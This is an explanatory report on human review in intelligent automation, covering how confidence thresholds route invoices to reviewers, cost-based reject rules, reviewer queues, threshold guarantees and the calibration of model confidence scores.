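# Human review, confidence thresholds and self-learning models in intelligent automation

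## What is intelligent automation, and how do its decisions go wrong?

Intelligent automation is software that carries out a business process and uses machine learning for the steps that fixed rules cannot handle. In machine learning, a program (the model) learns its behaviour from past examples (the training data) instead of following instructions a programmer wrote. Companies use intelligent automation to pay invoices, sort insurance claims, route customer requests and decide on credit. The rule-based part does the same thing every time, but the model's answers are only probably right, and some are wrong.

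### From fixed rules to learned models

The older, rule-following part is called robotic process automation, or RPA. An RPA "robot" is a program that uses the same screens as a clerk. It logs in with a password, copies data from one application, applies a set of rules and enters the result in another. Lacity and Willcocks (2021), in *Becoming Strategic with Intelligent Automation*, trace the name to Blue Prism, a British company founded in 2001. Its marketing chief began using the name for the company's product in about 2012, and competitors adopted it for theirs.

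RPA works only when the data arrive in a fixed structure and someone has anticipated the case. It cannot process a scanned page or a complaint in free text. Laakmann, Ciftci and Janiesch (2025), in *A Nascent Taxonomy of Machine Learning in Intelligent Robotic Process Automation*, point out that a robot built from a recording of the normal course of work may miss the exceptions.

Vendors therefore combined RPA with machine learning, and practitioners began to call the result intelligent automation. The machine-learning step can read a page by turning its image into named values, classify an email as a report of a network fault, predict which account a cost belongs to, or decide whether a claim qualifies for payment. Laakmann and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of uses of AI in RPA involve recognising text or images to process documents. The logic around the machine-learning step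 usually stays rule-based, which keeps the process predictable.

Lacity and Willcocks describe how IBM's outsourcing business divided the work this way in 2017. An RPA robot opens each support email and logs it as a ticket. A learned tool, trained on thousands of old tickets, assigns a category, and the robot passes the ticket to the matching team. When the tool's confidence is low, a person chooses the team, and that choice goes back to the tool as a new example. A pure RPA process would not need to hand tickets to a person in this way. O'Reilly's *Reviewing Predictions and Human in the Loop*, a textbook chapter for Blue Prism users, treats this as one of the biggest differences between RPA and intelligent automation, because the outcomes of intelligent automation are not certain and people have to review some of them.

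Two newer kinds of system also matter here. A large language model is trained on vast amounts of text and produces text in response to written instructions. An AI agent, usually built around such a model, chooses its own next steps and carries them out through other software.

### One invoice, from arrival to payment

Suppose a supplier emails an invoice as a PDF. In *MADP*, Gosmar and Zenezini (2026) describe a pipeline in live use in enough detail to trace the invoice through it. Gosmar works for the software vendor Tesisquare, so the paper's performance figures call for some caution.

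An image classifier examines the top 40% of the page, where logos and headings appear, and identifies the supplier and the type of document. It was right on 95.3% of 5,000 test documents. Its answer selects the extraction template, so a mistake can affect every later step. The software then separates any invoices that arrived in one file and converts each page into structured text. A large language model extracts the fields, such as the invoice number, the dates, the tax and the total. This step produces the first confidence scores, which are numbers that should show how likely each output is to be correct.

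Fixed rules then check that the subtotal plus tax equals the total, that the invoice date precedes the due date, and that the tax rate is one the law allows. When these checks pass, the pipeline raises the scores of the checked fields to near certainty, even if the language model's own score was moderate. This makes sense for misread digits, which usually break the sum, but the checks can't detect a correct sum payable to the wrong supplier. Lonkar (2026) argues in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, a theoretical paper without test data, that such checks should be reported separately, so that figures that happen to add up cannot hide a bad reading.

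An invoice goes to a human reviewer if it fails a check or if a score falls below the confidence threshold. This threshold is the score at or above which an output takes effect without review. Gosmar and Zenezini give 80–90% as the usual setting. *KIEval* (2025), a paper on measuring document extraction, describes the same arrangement as common in RPA systems. Tungsten Automation's product manual *Validate documents* states that fully valid documents do not appear on the reviewer's screen.

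Human-in-the-loop review means a person checks a model's output and can change it before it takes effect. In the MADP pipeline, the reviewer sees the page beside the extracted values, with the low-scoring fields highlighted. Reviewing a flagged document takes about 45 seconds, compared with about 120 seconds each to process the same invoices entirely by hand. Lonkar distinguishes four outcomes: the reviewer corrects an error, accepts an error, changes a correct value, or passes an unclear case to someone else.

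For each correction, the system stores the old value, the new value, the field, the document type and the supplier category. Gosmar and Zenezini's software uses these records to rewrite the language model's instructions, without changing the model itself. Other systems train on the corrections. *CloudScan* (Palm, Winther and Laws, 2017) describes an early commercial example that added every invoice a user had accepted to its training data, including those where the user had made a mistake.

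Two steps remain before payment. The first is coding, which means booking the cost to the right account. Northeastern University's *Learning from Accountants* (2026), by a researcher who works with the vendor PredictAP, describes models that predict the supplier, the property and the ledger account, give each prediction its own score, and send the invoices they are least certain about to a clerk. The second step is matching. IBM explains that a two-way match compares the invoice with the purchase order, and a three-way match adds the note confirming that the goods arrived. Invoices that the platform can reconcile go to payment. The others go to a person, whose decisions again return to the model as examples.

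### Four kinds of error

How much an error matters depends on where it occurs. A wrong letter in a product description does no harm, but reading 1,250.00 as 12,500.00, an example from Lonkar, makes the amount ten times too large. For the safeguards, how the error arises and what confidence score it receives matter more than where it occurs.

A streak of toner through an invoice number can make it doubtful whether a character is a 5 or an S. The model picks one and gives it a low confidence score, so a person checks the page and decides. Confidence thresholds exist for this kind of error, and they handle it well.

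A model can be wrong and still report high confidence. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, tested two general-purpose models for OCBC, a bank in Singapore, on public collections of invoices and order forms. In one case, a model mistook the time the page was printed for the date of issue and rated its confidence at 0.943. In another, it confused sender and recipient, at 0.953. Both errors would have passed a confidence threshold of 0.90. The team picked these cases as illustrations, so they are not evidence of how often such errors happen. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) had already described an image model that labels a white dog a cat with high confidence because its training data did not represent white dogs, and warned that confidence scores typically don't help find such errors.

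A model can go wrong when it receives a kind of input that was absent from its training data. For example, a model trained only on invoices might receive a supplier's credit note, which reduces what the firm owes, and report the total as an amount to pay. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Performance on Document Image Classifiers* (2022) tested software that sorts documents by type. Accuracy fell by roughly 15–30% on documents of familiar types from unfamiliar sources, and the classifiers struggled to tell these from documents that belonged to no known type. The loss can be smaller within a single type. Palm and colleagues measured F1, which combines the share of fields a system finds with the share of its answers that are right (1 is perfect). Their newer model scored 0.891 on familiar invoice layouts and 0.840 on unfamiliar ones. Both results predate today's general-purpose models, but Jin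 and colleagues still name unfamiliar templates as the weak point of one part of their 2026 scoring method, and they rely on the threshold to send such pages to a person.

Some errors are caused by drift, a change in incoming cases, or in what counts as the right answer, that makes a trained model less accurate. Suppose the finance department renumbers its cost accounts in April. The invoices look the same as in March, but the model's old answers are now wrong. *Ex Ante Estimation of Payable Relief and Compensation Timing for Supplier Selection* (2026) describes invoice networks as especially exposed to drift because the participants, payment terms and settlement policies all change over time. That study predicts outcomes across many firms and doesn't cover reading single documents, but a new payment policy would disrupt a coding model too. Testing before launch gives little warning of drift.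 *Drift Happens* (2026) notes that a model can score well on the standard test, which uses examples held back from the same period as the training data, and still fail on later cases.

These categories overlap because doubt and confidence describe the score, while novelty and drift describe the cause. If the credit note gets a low score, a reviewer sees it and little harm follows, but if it gets a high score, it goes straight to payment.

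### Why one error can become thousands

A model treats similar invoices in the same way, so it repeats its mistakes, whereas a tired clerk's mistakes are scattered and differ from a colleague's. Jin and colleagues had each model extract the same fields five times and found that agreement between the answers was a poor guide to correctness, because many of the errors were systematic, meaning the model gave the same wrong value each time. They also observe that a bank's documents mostly follow recurring templates. This normally helps, since the system soon has earlier examples to compare with, but it also means that a template the model misreads will recur the next month. If the model mistakes the print time for the issue date on one supplier's invoices, and that supplier sends 400 a month, it will record 2,400 wrong dates in six months.

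These invoices may all have high confidence scores, so they pass the threshold and skip human review. They also pass the arithmetic checks, because their sums are correct. Since nobody reviews or corrects them, the store of corrections has no record of the problem. The firm may first hear of it from an auditor or from a supplier complaining about a late payment. Spot checks on invoices that skipped review can reveal the problem sooner. Jin and colleagues describe such sampling as mandatory in banking.

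### The example: 10,000 invoices a month

This report compares the safeguards using one invented example, a firm that receives 10,000 invoices a month. The firm's model gets 500 of them wrong, meaning that at least one value affecting the payment or the accounts is incorrect in each.

The 5% is a round number used to keep the arithmetic simple, not an estimate. Published figures vary widely. In a sample of 100 documents, Gosmar and Zenezini's pipeline reached 92.5% accuracy without human corrections and 98.5% with them. Jin and colleagues tested two general-purpose models, which, before any extra checks, matched the reference value on only 52–64% of the extracted fields, depending on the model and the collection.

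Three measures describe what happens to the 500.

- Coverage is the share of all cases that take effect without review.
- The automated error rate is the share of wrong outputs among the cases that nobody reviewed.
- The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs sent to reviewers that the reviewers correct.

If the firm reviews nothing, coverage is 100%, the automated error rate is 5%, and 6,000 wrong invoices go through in a year. If it reviews everything, coverage is zero and review takes 125 hours a month, at 45 seconds per invoice. The number of errors left then depends entirely on the catch rate.

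Vendors' "automation rates" may measure something other than coverage. Gosmar and Zenezini report a rate of 97.0% for 955 live documents, but that rate counts every document that stayed inside their pipeline, including any that a person corrected there.

So the firm has two safeguards. People check the model's answers and correct the wrong ones. A threshold on the confidence score determines which answers they check, because checking all of them would use up time the firm hoped to save.

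The dispute concerns the model itself. A firm can retrain it on newer data, including the reviewers' corrections, and put the new version into live use (redeployment). Laakmann and colleagues examined three leading RPA products in spring 2023 and found no autonomous learning in any of them. Northeastern University reports that by 2026 PredictAP was retraining its models every day on customers' corrections. The university's account also warns that a model that learns too slowly makes clerks fix the same error repeatedly, while one that learns too fast may pick up a clerk's mistake.

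One way to control changes to a model is sign-off, a named person's approval of a particular version before it goes live. Another is a release test, an automatic check that the new version must pass. Self-learning here means that a model updates from new data and the updated version goes live without sign-off, whether or not it must pass a release test. Some people would let the model that approves payments change this way overnight, while others want a person to approve each new version first.

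## How does a confidence threshold decide which cases a person reviews?

It is simple to send every output that scores below the threshold to a person, but harder to choose the threshold. A firm that keeps its software's default threshold of 0.90 has made a financial decision, usually without doing the calculation.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

For one invoice, let p be the probability that the model's output is correct, C the cost of an error that goes through, r the cost of one review, and d the fraction of errors that reviewers catch.

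If nobody reviews the invoice, the expected cost is (1 − p)C. If someone does, the firm pays r for certain and still bears the errors the reviewer misses, which cost (1 − d)(1 − p)C on average. Review is therefore cheaper when

r + (1 − d)(1 − p)C < (1 − p)C,

which simplifies to

d(1 − p)C > r.

The left side is the loss a review prevents on average. Solving for p gives the threshold, 1 − r/(dC). A review saves more than it costs only when p is below this threshold.

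Suppose a review costs $2, counting the clerk's time, the software and the delay, and an error costs $100. If reviewers catch every error, the threshold is 1 − 2/100, or 0.98. If they catch 80%, it is 0.975, and if they catch half, it is 0.96. A firm with weaker reviewers should therefore send them fewer invoices, because each review prevents less loss but still costs $2. If reviewers catch only 2% of errors, no review is worth paying for.

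The formula assumes that reviewers never change a correct value to a wrong one. Suppose they do this to a share s of the correct values they see, and that each such mistake also costs $100. Review is then worth its cost only when (d(1 − p) − sp)C exceeds r. With d at 0.8 and s at just 1%, the threshold drops from 0.975 to about 0.963. Even a small s matters because most invoices in a review queue are correct. The formula also assumes that the confidence score p is the true probability that a value is correct, which a firm has to check separately.

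### Chow's reject rule

The idea comes from machines that read printed characters. C. K. Chow derived the rule in 1957 and worked out its consequences in a 1970 paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, 1977). In this work, a "reject" means the machine withholds its answer and the character goes to a second scan or manual inspection.

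Chow's machine calculates the probability of each possible character and picks the most probable one. It accepts that answer if its probability is at least 1 − t, and otherwise rejects it. The best t is (cost of a reject − cost of a correct answer) / (cost of an error − cost of a correct answer). If a correct answer costs nothing, a reject costs $2 and an error costs $100, then t is 0.02, so the machine accepts answers with a probability of at least 0.98.

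This is the formula above with a catch rate of 1. Chow assigned the same cost to every reject and did not model what the inspector did next, which is reasonable when the inspector only has to recognise a letter. A firm whose reviewers miss errors has to include the catch rate, d, in the formula.

Chow showed that the automated error rate cannot exceed t, because every accepted output has at most a t chance of being wrong. A threshold of 0.98 therefore keeps the error rate at or below 2%, provided the scores are true probabilities. To decide which cases a person reviews, the rule only needs each score to fall on the right side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

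### Sorting the 10,000 invoices

Suppose the firm with 10,000 invoices a month, 500 of them with errors, sets its threshold at 0.98. If 8,000 invoices reach the threshold and pass without review, including 80 with errors, coverage is 80% and the automated error rate is 1%. Reviewers check the other 2,000, of which 420 contain errors. That is about one in five, compared with one in twenty overall.

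The table shows the errors left each month and the total cost of reviews and errors, at $2 a review and $100 an error.

| Policy | Reviews | Reviewers catch all | Reviewers catch 80% | Reviewers catch 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | 500 errors, $50,000 | 500 errors, $50,000 | 500 errors, $50,000 |
| Threshold at 0.98 | 2,000 | 80 errors, $12,000 | 164 errors, $20,400 | 290 errors, $33,000 |
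| Review everything | 10,000 | 0 errors, $20,000 | 100 errors, $30,000 | 250 errors, $45,000 |

Reviewing every invoice always leaves the fewest errors, but it is never the cheapest policy here, because checking the 8,000 high-scoring invoices costs $16,000 and prevents at most $8,000 of loss.

Better reviewers cannot reduce the 80 errors above the threshold, because nobody looks at those invoices. But as reviewers catch fewer of the errors in the review queue, the queue comes to hold most of the errors that remain. When they catch only half, 210 of the 290 remaining errors are on invoices that a person has looked at, and raising the threshold does little to reduce those.

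### The trade-off between coverage and errors

Raising the threshold sends more cases to people and usually lowers the error rate among the cases handled automatically. A firm can plot the share of cases reviewed against this error rate and choose a point on the curve.

As the confidence threshold rises, each extra review removes fewer errors on average. Chow proved that the number of errors removed per extra case sent to review equals t, which is one minus the confidence threshold. At a threshold of 0.80, the next 100 invoices sent to review contain about 20 errors, compared with about two at 0.98.

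Alves and Vermeersch (2026), of Egen AI in Chicago, tested several ways of scoring confidence in a small language model's answers in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*. The model correctly answered 81% of 10,705 questions, almost all of which asked it to find an answer in a given passage. The best confidence scores came from a small classifier trained to predict, from the model's internal state, whether an answer was correct.

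With that score, 85.5% of answers could take effect without review at 90% accuracy, 62.1% at 95%, and 38.2% at 97%. These figures imply that about 72% of the answers sent to review at the 90% setting were wrong. Of the answers added to the queue by raising the accuracy target to 95%, about 23% were wrong, and of those added by raising it to 97%, about 8% were. Alves and Vermeersch report that 43% of all the answers in the review queue at the 95% setting were wrong.

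The curve depends heavily on which score the firm uses. The table shows each score's coverage when the automated error rate was kept within a limit.

| Confidence score | Error rate up to 10% | Up to 5% | Up to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |
| Average probability of the words in the answer | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| Same model asked afterwards to grade the answer | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
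| Confidence the model stated with its answer | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained classifier, on six unfamiliar collections | 39.1% | 20.7% | 9.0% |

The two scores obtained by asking the model took only 13 and 8 distinct values across all the answers, which left few places to set a threshold. The test used reading questions and a model with about two billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems, so the percentages are a poor guide to results on invoices. The fall in the last row is a more general warning, because it remained even when Alves and Vermeersch chose the thresholds again on the new collections.

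A firm can choose its point on the curve from costs, from a maximum error rate or from the number of reviews it can staff. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compared these three problems mathematically:

- Given the cost of an error and of a rejection, minimise the total.
- Given a maximum automated error rate, maximise coverage.
- Given a minimum coverage, minimise the automated error rate.

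They proved that all three lead to a rule that accepts a case when its expected loss is below a cut-off and rejects it when the loss is above, with only the cut-off differing. If the invoice firm has staff for 2,000 reviews a month, it can rank the invoices by score and review the lowest fifth without estimating any costs. This is often the practical choice, since the cost of a damaged supplier relationship is hard to state in dollars. A rough cost estimate is still worth making because it can show that the firm should pay for more or fewer than 2,000 reviews.

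Franc and colleagues also showed that these rules work as long as the score ranks cases correctly by expected loss. A firm with a target error rate can therefore find the cut-off by testing, even if a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of being correct.

### One threshold or several

A single threshold requires the same confidence for a $40 stationery bill as for a $40,000 equipment invoice. Chow's rule extends easily to costs that differ from case to case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a separate rejection cost for each input, so the threshold varies with the input.

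Changing C in the formula has the same effect. With $2 reviews and a catch rate of 80%, the threshold is 0.75 if an error costs $10 and 0.9975 if it costs $1,000. If an error costs less than $2.50, review isn't worthwhile at any score.

Confidence thresholds work less well for very large amounts. An error that costs $100,000 requires a threshold of 0.999975, and checking whether a score can be right that often would take an enormous test set. A fixed limit on the amount is safer. In *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI*, Sarker (2026) proposes a routing policy that combines a confidence test with such a limit. The policy multiplies the impact of a decision by one minus the confidence in it, and lets the decision take effect only if that product is small and the impact is below a cap. The framework is an independent researcher's design,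 supported only by simulations on synthetic decisions, but the cap makes sense even without field data.

Fields also need separate thresholds. A wrong bank account number costs more than a wrong product description, so the threshold for account numbers should be higher. The chance of an error also grows with the number of fields. If an invoice has ten fields that matter, each correct with probability 0.98, and their errors are independent, all ten are correct only about 82% of the time. To reach 0.98 for the whole invoice, each field needs about 0.998. A firm that calculates its threshold per invoice and then applies it per field will let through far more errors than it planned.

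Decisions to pay and to refuse an insurance claim may also need different thresholds. Paying a false claim loses money, while refusing a valid one harms a customer and may lead to a dispute, so the two decisions have different values of C. Separate thresholds also help when the estimated probabilities contain errors. Chow's single threshold is then no longer the best choice, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes one for each output class instead. For example, if a model is overconfident only when it answers "refuse", a higher threshold on refusals corrects this without sending more payments to review. The firm needs enough checked examples in every class to set these thresholds, because one based on 30 refused claims would depend mostly on chance.

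### When reviewers cannot keep up

The cost formula assumes that a reviewer is always available. At 45 seconds each, the 2,000 flagged invoices take 25 hours a month. Suppose the firm has set aside 30 hours, enough for 2,400 invoices. If a new invoice layout lowers the model's scores and doubles the flagged invoices to 4,000, the backlog grows by 1,600 a month until someone changes the threshold or hires more reviewers.

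Delays appear well before that point. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses standard results on waiting lines to model a team that checks AI output. If ρ is the share of the team's capacity in use, the average wait is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ). The invoice reviewers are at 83%, which makes that factor 5. With 14% more work, or 2,280 flagged invoices, they would be at 95% and the factor would be 19, so the average wait would be almost four times as long. Waits also grow when review times vary more, and errors missed in review add to that variation when they come back as long correction jobs.

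Bartolucci and Vivo then modeled how a sensible reviewer responds to a crowded queue. The reviewer lets more low-risk and medium-risk outputs through unchecked and spends less time checking the rest. Both responses are rational, since every minute on one case delays all the others, but they change the safeguard without anyone deciding to change it. In the cost formula, the effective threshold and d both drop, just when the automated system may be making more mistakes. Bartolucci and Vivo's model is theoretical and uses no field data. A firm could test it by checking whether its reviewers correct less on busy days.

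It's better to make the adjustment openly. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) derives the best policy for a language model that can pass questions to a limited pool of experts. The threshold is still one minus the ratio of review cost to error cost, but the review cost now includes the delay that each additional case causes for later ones. If a full day's backlog raises the review cost from $2 to $10, the invoice threshold falls from 0.98 to 0.90, assuming perfect reviewers.

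When the review queue is full, the policy cannot send it any more cases, so the model's answer stands however low its score. That suits a help desk that must reply at once. But an invoice can usually wait, and holding back a doubtful payment for three days is often cheaper than making a wrong one. A firm should decide in advance what its software does when the queue is full, because a system that pays by default will stop sending doubtful invoices for review on the days when it receives the most of them.

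### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

A firm usually sets its threshold on a sample of past cases with known answers. Accuracy may be lower on new cases if the model happened to do unusually well on that sample. Alves and Vermeersch chose thresholds on nine tenths of their questions and tested them on the remaining tenth. Their best confidence score met its accuracy target in the test. Another score, with a threshold set for 97% accuracy, reached only 94.2%, so 5.8% of the automated answers were wrong, almost twice the intended 3%.

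Conformal risk control is a method that allows for this kind of luck. For the invoices it works as follows.

1. The firm draws 1,000 invoices at random, including high-scoring ones, and has experts establish the right values.
2. It counts an invoice as a failure if it is wrong and would pass unreviewed. Raising the threshold can only reduce the number of failures.
3. It sets a limit, say failures on 1% of all invoices.
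4. It picks the lowest threshold at which the number of failures plus one, divided by 1,001, is no more than 1%. This allows nine failures in the sample.

The added one stands for the next invoice, which the method counts in advance as a failure. If the sample and the next invoice come from the same mix in random order, the next invoice is equally likely to be any of the 1,001, so the chance that it is an unreviewed error is at most 1%. This limit holds for any model, even one with bad scores, though bad scores send more invoices to review.

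The limit applies to errors as a share of all invoices, whereas the automated error rate is the share of unreviewed invoices that are wrong. At 80% coverage, a 1% limit allows up to 1.25% of unreviewed invoices to be wrong. A second family of methods, which Alves and Vermeersch describe as treating threshold choice as a multiple testing problem, can limit the automated error rate itself. The firm tests whether the data rule out an error rate above the limit at each candidate threshold, and keeps only the thresholds that pass. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of unreviewed invoices are wrong, a firm needs 299 of them without a single error, or 773 with three errors. It needs more if it tries several thresholds without fixing their order beforehand.

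These guarantees hold only if their assumptions do. After drift, the sample no longer represents new invoices. If the experts who labelled the sample missed errors, the limit is wrong by an unknown amount. The guarantee also covers only the average over all invoices, so the error rate can be, for example, 0.5% for regular suppliers and 10% for new ones. Reviewers' ordinary corrections cannot serve as the sample, because they come almost entirely from low-scoring invoices.

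Retraining also causes difficulty, because a threshold chosen for one version of a model carries no guarantee for the next. In *Careful Judge*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA, MIT and Stanford describe CARE, a system that keeps learning from reviewers and recalculates its threshold as it learns. For each new case, a statistical model first corrects the AI's answer and confidence, using reviewers' decisions on similar earlier cases. The system then compares the corrected confidence with a threshold based on past reviewed cases, each scored by a version of the model that had not trained on it. Because those cases are not a random sample, the system weights them to compensate. A case below the threshold goes to a person, whose answer is final and is used in the next update. The researchers prove that the chance of a wrong final decision stays within the chosen limit at every step.

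They tested CARE on four public datasets of yes-or-no decisions, repeating each test ten times with the cases in a new random order. The tasks were predicting near-collisions in driving, spotting hate speech, spotting workplace hazards on video, and deciding whether a robot should carry out an instruction. The comparison method set one threshold on the AI's original confidence and did not learn. The table gives the results for a 5% limit, with the last column calculated from the others.

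| Task | Cases per test | Sent to review by the fixed method | Sent to review by CARE | CARE's errors, share of all cases | CARE's errors, share of unreviewed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-collisions | 10,000 | 50.3% | 26.6% | 4.4% | 5.9% |
| Hate speech (one of eight detectors) | 7,054 | 54.0% | 21.5% | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| Workplace hazards | 1,100 | 57.1% | 21.7% | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| Robot instructions | 1,437 | 90.5% | 50.8% | 4.8% | 9.7% |

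CARE needed far fewer reviews than the fixed method. Part of the difference is that the fixed method's figure includes the 10–20% of cases used to set it up. But CARE also learned to send fewer cases to review. In the driving test, the share fell from 43.8% of the first thousand cases to 25.6% of the last thousand.

CARE limits the error rate across all cases and counts reviewed cases as error-free, so the error rate among automated decisions can be higher than the limit. In the robot task, the system met its 5% limit even though almost one in ten of the unreviewed decisions was wrong, as the final column shows.

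No person took part in the tests. The "reviewer" was the answer recorded in the dataset or, for driving, a more detailed simulation, so the reviews were error-free by construction. The model was wrong on 8.6% of the last thousand driving cases, and after review 3.7% of the final decisions were still wrong. If real reviewers had caught only half of the errors sent to them, about 6% of the final decisions would have been wrong, which is over the limit, and the missed errors would also have gone into the training data.

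Zhang and colleagues state that errors stayed below every limit they tested, but their appendix gives average error rates of up to 5.31% at the 5% limit for the eight hate-speech detectors, even with perfect reviewers. Their software also approximates some calculations that the proof requires. The random ordering matters more for a firm because it removes any drift from the test. Invoices arrive in the order that suppliers send them, and April's may differ from March's. The tests show that a system can learn from reviewers and cut their workload while staying close to a limit, but under conditions that an accounts department would rarely have.

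### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold uses only the model's confidence, so a person reviews every case that scores below it, including cases that are just as hard for the person as for the model. Learning-to-defer methods also estimate which cases the person is likely to get right. Alves and Vermeersch describe this line of research as an extension of models that can decline to answer.

Let q be the probability that the output is correct after a person has reviewed it. Passing the case on pays when the improvement is worth more than the review, so the rule becomes

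(q − p)C > r.

If a review costs $2 and an error costs $100, a review is worthwhile only when it raises the chance of a correct output by more than two percentage points. Suppose the model's chance of being correct, p, is 0.70 on each of two invoices. On the first, a stamp covers part of the total, but a clerk can work it out from the line items, so the chance of a correct output after review, q, is 0.98 and the review is worth $28. On the second, the scan has cut off the supplier's tax number, which the clerk can't see either, so q is only 0.71 and the review is worth $1. A confidence threshold of 0.98 sends both invoices to the clerk, while learning to defer sends only the first. The second still has a 30% chance of error, which is too high to accept, so it needs a different remedy, such as asking the supplier for a new copy.

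The earlier cost formula is a special case of this rule. If reviewers catch a share d of the errors and wrongly change a share s of the correct outputs, then q − p = d(1 − p) − sp. The cost formula sets s to zero and uses the same d for every case, while learning to defer lets d and s vary from case to case.

To build such a system, a firm collects cases for which it has the model's answer, the reviewer's answer and the correct answer. It then trains a second model to predict from the invoice whether the reviewer will be right, and routes each new case by comparing the two predictions. A more ambitious version trains the router and the main model together, so that the main model's training can focus on the cases it will handle.

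The main obstacle is getting the data. Corrections alone don't show when a reviewer was wrong, so someone has to determine the correct answers independently. The firm also needs reviewers' answers on a random selection of invoices, including ones the model was sure about, or it will have no data on q where p is high. The estimates go out of date when staff leave or gain experience, and they may differ from one clerk to another. A firm with three reviewers and a few hundred checked cases will probably do better with one measured catch rate and a few separate thresholds.

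## How can a firm tell whether its confidence scores deserve trust?

A firm needs its confidence scores to have two properties, calibration and discrimination. Scores are calibrated if they match the actual rate of correct outputs, so that about 90% of the outputs scored 0.9 are correct. They discriminate well if correct outputs tend to score higher than wrong ones. Scores can have either property without the other, so a firm that tests only for calibration may end up with scores that don't help it choose which cases to review.

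### Three vendors and one batch of invoices

Suppose three vendors score the same 10,000 invoices, 500 of which are wrong.

Vendor A gives all 10,000 invoices a confidence score of 0.95. The scores are perfectly calibrated because 95% of the invoices are correct, but they don't show which invoices are more likely to be wrong. A threshold of 0.98 sends every invoice to review, and a threshold of 0.95 sends none.

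Vendor B scores 8,000 invoices at 0.99 and gets 80 of them wrong. It scores the other 2,000 at 0.79 and gets 420 wrong. Both scores match the share of invoices it got right, and a threshold of 0.98 sends human reviewers the 2,000 invoices that contain most of the errors.

Vendor C sorts the invoices into the same two groups but scores them 0.70 and 0.40. Both numbers are far too low, so a threshold of 0.98 again sends everything to review. But if the firm lowers the threshold to 0.70, it gets the same review queue as with vendor B.

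| Vendor | Calibration error | AUC | Brier score | Reviews at a threshold of 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.048 | 10,000 |
| B | 0 | 0.84 | 0.041 | 2,000 |
| C | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.139 | 10,000 |

To find the calibration error, the firm groups outputs by confidence score, takes the gap between the average score and the share correct in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. AUC (area under the curve) measures discrimination as the chance that a random correct output scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, so a lower Brier score is better.

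The Brier score mixes both properties. If y is the share of outputs that are correct, it equals

calibration part − discrimination part + y(1 − y).

Vendor C's Brier score is 0.0977 − 0.0064 + 0.0475, or about 0.139. Vendor A's first two parts are zero, so its Brier score is 0.0475. A firm that compared only Brier scores would prefer A, although of the two, only C's confidence score can sort the invoices.

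### What recalibration can repair

Vendor C's fault is easy to correct. A common method, Platt scaling, converts each score p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), multiplies that by a, adds b, and converts back to a probability. The firm chooses a and b to fit a sample of checked invoices. Here a = 2.61 and b = 2.38 turn 0.70 into 0.99 and 0.40 into 0.79, which are vendor B's scores.

Such a formula can't help vendor A, because equal scores stay equal. It also can't move a wrong invoice's score below a right one's, because it keeps the scores in the same order. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) notes that rescaling doesn't change two measures of how well a model performs when it answers only if confident, because they depend on the order of the scores.

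Some methods reduce the calibration error by pushing all scores towards the average. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) calls the resulting near-zero errors "degenerate" and leaves calibration error out when marking the best methods in its tables. A vendor that quotes only a calibration error may be offering scores like vendor A's.

### Where the scores come from

A document classifier gives each possible type a number, and the numbers add up to 1. The largest is the confidence score. If the classifier has no category for "none of these", a document of an unknown type can still get a high confidence score.

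A large language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates a probability for each token but not for the answer as a whole, so developers have to derive the answer's confidence score some other way.

One way to compute a confidence score is to average the token probabilities. Suppose an invoice number has ten tokens, and the model gives nine of them a probability of 0.999 and a smudged one 0.5. The usual average, the geometric mean, is 0.93, so the invoice number passes a threshold of 0.90 although it is about as likely to be wrong as right. Using the lowest token probability instead would catch this case. Which tokens are averaged also matters. In Alves and Vermeersch's test of confidence scores, the average had an AUC of 0.80 when it covered only the answer, but 0.64 when it also covered the formatting and an explanation.

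Asking the model for a confidence score along with its answer is cheaper. This self-reported confidence works with any model, including those whose suppliers don't reveal token probabilities. A developer can also ask a second model, or the same one in a separate request, to judge the answer. The judge has its own biases, and a model that judges its own work may repeat the same misreading of the page.

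The last option is to train a small model to predict whether an output is correct, using past outputs that the firm has graded as right or wrong. The predictor can use the language model's internal state, if the firm has access to it, or only the input and output text. Unlike the other methods, it needs many graded examples.

### Alves and Vermeersch's comparison

Alves and Vermeersch tested all of these language-model scores on Google's Gemma 2 2B, using reading questions from SQuAD, a public collection, and 164 questions from TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice set built around common misconceptions. Software graded the answers, counting a SQuAD answer as correct if it contained a reference answer or shared enough words with one.

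The researchers trained four predictors on about 75,000 graded answers to other questions. The best predictor computes a weighted sum of 2,304 numbers from the model's internal state at the end of the answer, while the other three use only the text. The researchers also tested Laya, a "typed-decision" model that returns a probability for a set question, such as whether an answer is correct, without writing any text.

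| Score | AUC | Calibration error | After Platt scaling | Coverage at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor using the internal state | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.006 | 62.1% |
| Three predictors using only text | 0.80 | 0.23–0.30 | 0.008–0.02 | 9.0–22.7% |
| Average token probability | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 15.4% |
| Typed-decision model | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.2% |
| Same model as judge | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.5% |
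| Self-reported confidence | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.009 | 0.0% |

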